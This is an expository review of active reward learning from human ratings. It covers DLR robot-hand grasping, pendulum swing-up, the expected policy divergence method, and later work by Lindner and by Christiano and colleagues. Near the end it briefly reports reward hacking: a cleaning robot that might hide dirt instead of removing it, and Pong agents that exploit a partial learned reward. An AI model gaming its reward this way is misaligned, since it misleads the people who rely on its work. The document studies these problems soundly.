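The robot was a five-finger hand from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on a seven-joint KUKA arm. It had to pick up a cardboard box measuring 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres. Two metal bars inside brought the weight to 350 grams, so that the hand could not succeed with a very unstable grip or by squashing the cardboard. The robot had no camera and no information about the box. It calculated the fingertip forces from the joint torques, and these forces were the reward model's only features.

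Daniel and colleagues ran three trials with λ = 3, each with 150 rollouts in ten cycles of 15. A person rated the queried grasps between −1,000 and 1,000. They had no correct reward function to measure progress against, so they graded the grasps separately after the experiments and did not use these grades to train the robot. A grasp scored −1 if the hand failed to lift the box or let it slip after a slight nudge, 0 if it held the box firmly but at the wrong angle, and 1 if it held the box firmly and kept its orientation.

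The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials. It used 6 ratings in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, or 4, 8 and 18 percent of the rollouts. As few as six ratings were enough for a hand with 15 joints because they only had to teach the robot which fingertip forces are good.

The third trial took more ratings because the outermost joint of the robot's thumb stopped working properly partway through. The robot improved quickly at first, but after about 80 rollouts its grasps got worse and its queries suddenly increased. It could no longer produce the forces that had earned good ratings, so it looked for another way to hold the box. This produced forces unlike any the person had rated, so it requested ratings for them and eventually succeeded again.

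Daniel and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can cope with sudden changes. It illustrates well why a robot should be able to ask again after it has apparently finished learning. But it happened once, by accident, and they ran no comparison with the same fault. A fixed reward formula might also have guided the robot to a new grasp, because the hand could still measure its fingertip forces.

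The group tried a fixed formula on the working hand. It used the same force measurements and rewarded the robot for reaching a target total force across all the fingers. The robot learned to lift the box reliably in two trials, and in the third it lifted the box in 10 of the last 15 attempts. The group expected that more practice would have made the robot reliable in the third trial too. But the robot did not keep the box in its original orientation, so even its firm grasps earned 0 rather than 1.

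The reward model had no direct measurement of orientation either. It could reward level grasps only because they produced a different pattern of forces from crooked ones, and the person's ratings showed which pattern was better. The hand-written formula added the forces together, which lost the pattern. So the experiment shows that a few ratings can capture something useful that a simple formula misses. An engineer who had looked at the forces in a few level grasps might have written a much better formula, with a separate target for each finger. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues concluded that learned rewards beat "naive" hand-coded ones. In 2015, they dropped the qualifier and wrote that learned rewards "can outperform" hand-coded ones, although they had not added a better formula to the grasping experiment.

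In a final trial, the robot had to pick up a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end. The group started the robot's reward model with the six ratings from the first box trial and allowed no new ones. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably. It had to find new joint positions, but the forces needed for a good grasp were evidently similar enough for the box and the pestle.

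This is probably the most useful result for anyone who has to give the ratings, because it suggests that one short session can be enough for several objects. However, it comes from a single trial with one new object, which the group chose to be similar in size. The total-force formula does not refer to the box either, so it might have worked on the pestle, at least for lifting it, but the group did not test that.

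### Limits of the design

Everyone who rated the real robot's grasps was a co-author of the paper, according to the 2015 article by Daniel and colleagues. The 2016 thesis describes the raters as Daniel and collaborators. The thesis abstract says that the teacher will not need to be a roboticist, but the chapter on ratings leaves non-expert users to future work. People who designed the method know what the robot measures and how it uses a rating, and they have probably thought about what should separate a 300 from a 600. A newcomer would have to invent a scale after seeing one or two grasps.

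Pinsler (2017) makes a similar criticism in *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences*, a master's thesis from the same university, with Jan Peters as an examiner. Raters give too much weight to what they see first, change their standards over time and use the scale differently from one another. Pinsler therefore kept the idea of an outcome-based reward model but trained it on comparisons. The thesis also points out that the earlier work had learned a reward for only one type of grasp. People pinch some objects between their fingertips and wrap the whole hand around others, and a pattern of forces that is right for one grip may be wrong for the other.

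Three trials are too few to predict how many ratings a new user should expect to give, and the number differed by a factor of two between the two trials without a fault. The group also never compared the learned grasps with ones that a person had taught by guiding the hand, even though its case against hand-written rewards rests on the finding that taught grasps are better. People can demonstrate grasping in this way, but ratings would be most valuable for skills they can't demonstrate, and the 2014 experiments included none.

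The threshold on the real hand is hard to explain from the simulations. Daniel and colleagues write that they used the simulated results to set the parameters, but they chose λ = 3, even though performance in simulation had begun to degrade at 2. They may have had a good reason, since the hand task may need less precision. In the reaching task every fraction of a unit changes the reward, while on the hand it may be enough to distinguish a dropped box, a crooked one and a level one. If a person's ratings varied by 100 points, λ = 3 would mean asking for a rating only when the model's uncertainty exceeded 300 points on a 2,000-point scale, which could well be precise enough for three broad kinds of result. But the group tried no other value on the hand, so the counts of 6 and 12 may depend heavily on a strict threshold that happened to suit this task.

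The most important omission is a run with randomly chosen queries. The method saves ratings in two ways: the reward model predicts ratings for rollouts that nobody has judged, and the acquisition function and threshold choose which rollouts a person should rate. Ordinary policy search does neither, so the reward model alone could explain why the active method needs far fewer ratings. Testing this would have required a run with the same Gaussian process, learning algorithm and number of ratings, but with the rated rollouts chosen at random. Wilson and colleagues had included random queries in their experiments two years earlier.

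Random queries might have done well on the robot hand. The 15 grasps in a cycle come from the same policy, which changes little from one cycle to the next, so many of them probably produce similar forces, and rating one gives information about the others. The simulations weakly support this, since four acquisition functions with quite different selection criteria ended with nearly the same reward. But they also used different numbers of ratings, so this comparison can't replace the missing run with random queries. The 2015 article doesn't include such a run either. The curve labelled "random sampling" in one of its graphs refers to a way of calculating the new acquisition function.

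The trial in which the robot's thumb broke is the best evidence in the 2014 results that active querying itself helped. The robot requested few ratings while its grasps were familiar and concentrated its requests after the break, when the old ratings were no longer very useful. If it had instead asked about a fixed number of random grasps in each cycle, its requests would have been spread evenly over the trial.

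## Tests and revisions of the idea since 2015

The four acquisition functions of 2014 score an outcome by its predicted reward and the model's uncertainty about it. They leave out the policy, although the robot needs the reward model only to improve its policy. A rating that makes the model more accurate is wasted if the robot would behave the same way without it. In 2015 Daniel and colleagues therefore added expected policy divergence (EPD), an acquisition function that picks the outcome whose rating would change the policy most.

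### Asking about what would change the policy

To score an outcome $o$, the program first updates the policy using the reward model as it stands, which gives a policy $\tilde\pi$. It then imagines that the person has given the outcome a rating $R$, adds this to the ratings so far, $D$, and refits the reward model. Finally it repeats the policy update from the same starting point, which gives $\pi^{*}$. Only the imagined rating can make the two policies differ. EPD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the ratings that the model considers plausible:

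$$\mathrm{EPD}(o)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim p(R\mid o,D)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The robot asks for a rating if the highest score is at least κ, a threshold that the programmer chooses.

Refitting the model for many imagined ratings would be slow, so the program tries only two, one above the predicted mean and one below. Each lies $\sigma-\sqrt{\beta}$ from the mean, with the 2015 version of $\sigma$, which includes the rating noise. The subtraction keeps the program from treating the person's inconsistency as something it could learn from. With more than about 20 controller settings, the divergence between the policies becomes numerically unstable. The program then compares the weights that the two updates give to each rollout $i$:

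$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\sum_i\gamma_i^{*}\log\frac{\gamma_i^{*}}{\tilde\gamma_i}.$$

In the earlier worked example, the person had rated one outcome 80, and probability of improvement led the robot to ask for no more ratings. With EPD, it asks again. Suppose the three unrated outcomes lie on the same side of the rated one, at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and $\eta$ stays at 50. For the farthest outcome, the imagined ratings are about 92 and −71. The higher rating would raise that outcome's share of the weight from 9 to 28 percent, and the lower would cut it to 2 percent. The average divergence is 0.107 for this outcome, 0.022 for the one at distance 0.5 and 0.0007 for the one at 0.1. With κ = 0.02, the robot asks about the farthest outcome, which might have been an excellent grasp.

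The low score at distance 0.1 also shows why the robot stops asking for ratings. A new rating there would move all four predictions in the same direction, by 4 to 9 points, which would change the weights little because they depend only on the differences between predictions. Once the policy has settled, most rollouts resemble ones the person has already rated, so another rating hardly changes their relative weights. The imagined ratings also move closer to the predicted mean as the model becomes more certain, and a rating exactly at the mean changes no predictions.

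Daniel and colleagues compared EPD with probability of improvement on the five-link arm, choosing the thresholds so that both would reach similar rewards. EPD needed fewer queries. Most of them came early, and they stopped at around 400 rollouts, when the policy had converged, while queries continued under probability of improvement. The comparison may slightly favor EPD. Probability of improvement ran with λ = 1.1, although the group had found learning stable up to 1.3, so a higher threshold might have saved queries with little loss in performance.

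A second comparison was more favourable to EPD. The group let the robot ask about rollouts from any earlier cycle and keep asking even if the top-scoring rollout already had a rating. Probability of improvement then used almost twice as many queries as before, even with a stricter threshold of 1.5, while EPD's behaviour barely changed. Both functions learned better without the restrictions, but probability of improvement reached its best reward sooner, so EPD saved the person's time rather than the robot's.

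The group also tried using fewer or more imagined ratings. Using only the pessimistic rating took less computing and worked about as well as using both. Using only the optimistic one required more queries. Ten random draws worked well but took more computing.

### Swinging up a pendulum

The next test was a simulated pendulum, a half-metre pole hanging from a motor. Daniel and colleagues describe the motor as too weak to lift the pole directly, so the robot has to swing it one way to build momentum and then the other way to bring it upright. EPD earned a slightly higher reward than probability of improvement with less than half as many queries.

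The reward model in this test had to learn little more than a straight line, because its only feature was a running total of how far the tip was from upright, and the programmed rater used the same total as the true reward, with noise added. This was true for both acquisition functions, so the comparison between them is fair, but it gives little indication of how many ratings a less obvious reward would require.

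On a real robot with a one-metre pole, the group gave the model a second feature, the pole's total energy over the movement. This helps distinguish attempts that build up momentum from attempts that push straight upwards. The right amount of energy is hard to specify in advance, but a person can recognise a good swing and let the model infer the amount. The robot learned to swing the pole up in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings over some 150 rollouts. In the third trial, it learned to use two preparatory swings.

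As on the robot hand, the authors gave the ratings themselves. They did not run probability of improvement on the real pendulum, so the eight ratings show that the method is practical but can't show whether EPD is the reason. The new function also needs tuning. The group set κ to 0.02 for the arm, 0.001 for the simulated pendulum and 0.005 for the real one. These values span a twentyfold range, and there is no rule for choosing one for a new task.

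### A rebuild in Delft

In the master's thesis *Segmented active reward learning* at Delft University of Technology, Olsthoorn (2017) rebuilt the method with EPD and a different policy learner. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm through a via point at a set time. In a harder version, the tip also had to follow a flat line at the end of the movement.

Olsthoorn divided each movement into four time segments and described each segment by the average position of the tip. One version of the reward model predicted a single rating for the whole movement, which was closer to the original method. The other used a separate Gaussian process for each segment, and the rater judged segments one at a time. The counts below include the ratings each model received before learning began, 8 for whole movements and 32 for segments. The figures for the programmed rater are averages over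 20 runs. Olsthoorn served as the human rater, and the figures for those ratings come from single runs.

| Task and rater | Ratings of whole movements | Ratings of segments |
|---|---|---|
| Via point, programmed | 20.5 | 40.4 |
| Via point, human | 25 | 42 |
| Via point and line, programmed | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| Via point and line, human | 41 | 38 |

All of this took 250 rollouts or fewer, so the low query counts of 2015 were not specific to one laboratory's program. With whole-movement ratings from the programmed rater, however, the tip missed the via point by an average of 1.5 centimetres, compared with less than a millimetre when the same learner had direct access to the reward formula. With the human rater, the miss was 0.9 centimetres. Olsthoorn attributes the smaller miss to a person's ability to reserve very high ratings for attempts that come very close, which rewards precision more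 strongly.

The human results for the harder task should be treated with some caution, because Olsthoorn writes that these runs went exceptionally well and that others did not. Luck plays a part because EPD doesn't favour good attempts over bad ones when choosing which to show the rater. If it happens to show a very accurate attempt, the rater can give it an outstanding mark, which moves the policy towards it.

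In the segment version, EPD often concentrated on one segment and ignored others that needed work. The ignored segments were always ones with low ratings. If a person rates one part of the movement from 1 to 100 and another from 1 to 5, only the first can change the policy much, so the robot keeps requesting ratings for it. Among other remedies, Olsthoorn suggested also showing the rater a few randomly chosen segments.

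The thesis also gives a misleading figure of roughly 1,000 expert evaluations for the original grasping task, when the three trials together had taken 45.

### A comparison with random queries

Neither the Darmstadt nor the Delft experiments tested whether chosen queries worked better than random ones. Lindner and colleagues tested this in 2021, using only simulated feedback, when they introduced a method called information directed reward learning. Like EPD, it is based on the idea that the reward model has to be accurate only where accuracy affects behaviour.

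They illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and can make only four moves. It doesn't know which foods the person likes. Either of two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so asking about those wouldn't help the robot choose. It needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which lie on different routes.

To apply this to larger problems, the program draws several reward functions that fit the answers so far and finds a good policy for each. If $\hat G(\pi)$ is the program's uncertain estimate of the total reward that a policy $\pi$ would earn, it picks the two policies for which the difference

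$$\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2)$$

is most uncertain. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.

The group compared this with EPD in small grid worlds, where a robot must find the most valuable of 20 objects among randomly placed walls. EPD found worse policies for the same number of queries. Lindner and colleagues explain that the query that changes the policy most may not be the most useful for finding the best one. Suppose two objects at opposite ends of the grid are worth 0.80 and 0.81. A rating that reveals the difference may send the robot the other way and change its behaviour almost everywhere, but the robot gains only 0.01. EPD would rank that query highly, while the newer method takes into account how much reward is at stake.

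This objection applies to EPD in general, but the margin by which it lost may partly reflect how the group adapted it. The policies in the grid worlds were deterministic, which leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence undefined, so the group instead counted the cells in which two policies chose different actions. That count includes cells the robot may never visit. They also imagined only an optimistic rating, the variant that had needed more queries in 2015. For each imagined rating, they solved the whole learning problem again, whereas the original method makes one small policy update.

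EPD has to solve it again for every possible query, which took too much computation for their larger tasks, so the comparison with random queries there uses other methods. A simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips of its movement. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings, which is the total reward of a policy trained on the true reward minus that of the learned policy. Lower is better, and the margins of error are at most 1.

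| How the program chose its queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Where the reward model was most uncertain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information directed, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information directed, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

This is the closest thing to the comparison missing from the 2014 paper, and the older acquisition functions did poorly in it. Expected improvement, one of the four the Darmstadt group tried, did no better than chance with the swimming robot and somewhat worse with the four-legged one. Asking wherever the model was most uncertain was slightly worse than chance with both. These rules led to questions about the whole corridor, including stretches irrelevant to the next improvement. The information-directed method started with clips near the starting point and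 used clips from farther along as the robot learned to travel further.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the robot hand. The corridor clips came from a fixed exploratory policy that covered the whole corridor, so many questions were irrelevant. The hand's grasps came from the policy being improved, which probably left less to gain from a clever acquisition function. The group also did not test probability of improvement, the acquisition function used on the hand.

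Another of their results supports the reasoning behind EPD, though not its formula. In the small test environments, the information directed method usually had a less accurate reward model overall than the other methods, even though it found better policies. Its questions had focused on what mattered for choosing a policy.

### Larger systems

By then the idea had already spread beyond robot laboratories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, treats the time that human judgement takes as a safety problem. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's work might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training attempt. If the robot instead learns from a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, it may learn to hide the dirt rather than remove it.

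One proposed remedy is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees its reward for only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. In the most interesting version, according to the agenda, the learner chooses when to see the reward. The agenda cites the 2014 paper as an example of predicting rewards from human feedback, and lists active selection separately as a possible extension, although the 2014 method already included it. One of the agenda's suggested first experiments is a pendulum swing-up with rewards shown for a random tenth of the attempts. The Darmstadt robot had learned a pendulum swing-up the year before with ratings for about a twentieth of its attempts, chosen actively.

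Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had helped write the agenda, soon took part in a much larger experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

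Christiano and colleagues selected queries in roughly the same way as the 2014 paper, which they cite as similar. A Gaussian process would have been impractical for inputs such as video frames, so they trained three neural networks to predict the person's choices and took disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person those on which the networks disagreed most. It had no equivalent of the 2014 paper's threshold for deciding whether to ask. Instead, the number of questions followed a schedule that tapered off during training.

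The group then replaced selection by disagreement with random choice and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Each run used 700 simulated answers on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. They averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games, and published them as learning curves. They concluded that choosing by disagreement is a crude approximation and that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer, but left that to future work.

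The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the group asked all of them at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task, and the programs exploited the gaps. In Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. This supports the 2014 decision to train the policy and the reward model together. But random queries spread throughout training provide the same benefit, so the result does not support using an acquisition function.

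In 2021, Lindner and colleagues applied a version of their method for neural networks to this kind of system, testing it on eight simulated robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons per run. On average it learned faster than random selection, but it did worse on a few tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah. Part of the variation may have come from the pool of possible questions, which for the new method also included clips from the extra policies it was training. When the group removed those clips, performance usually fell, but it rose on one task.

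The new method also took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for random selection. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on what human answers cost. For their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's computing cost about 25 dollars and the labour for 5,000 comparisons about 36 dollars, at the US minimum wage. At those prices, quadrupling the computing would add about 75 dollars, twice the cost of the human answers. The robot hand is different because a Gaussian process with a few dozen ratings needs almost no computing, while every question requires another grasp with a person watching.
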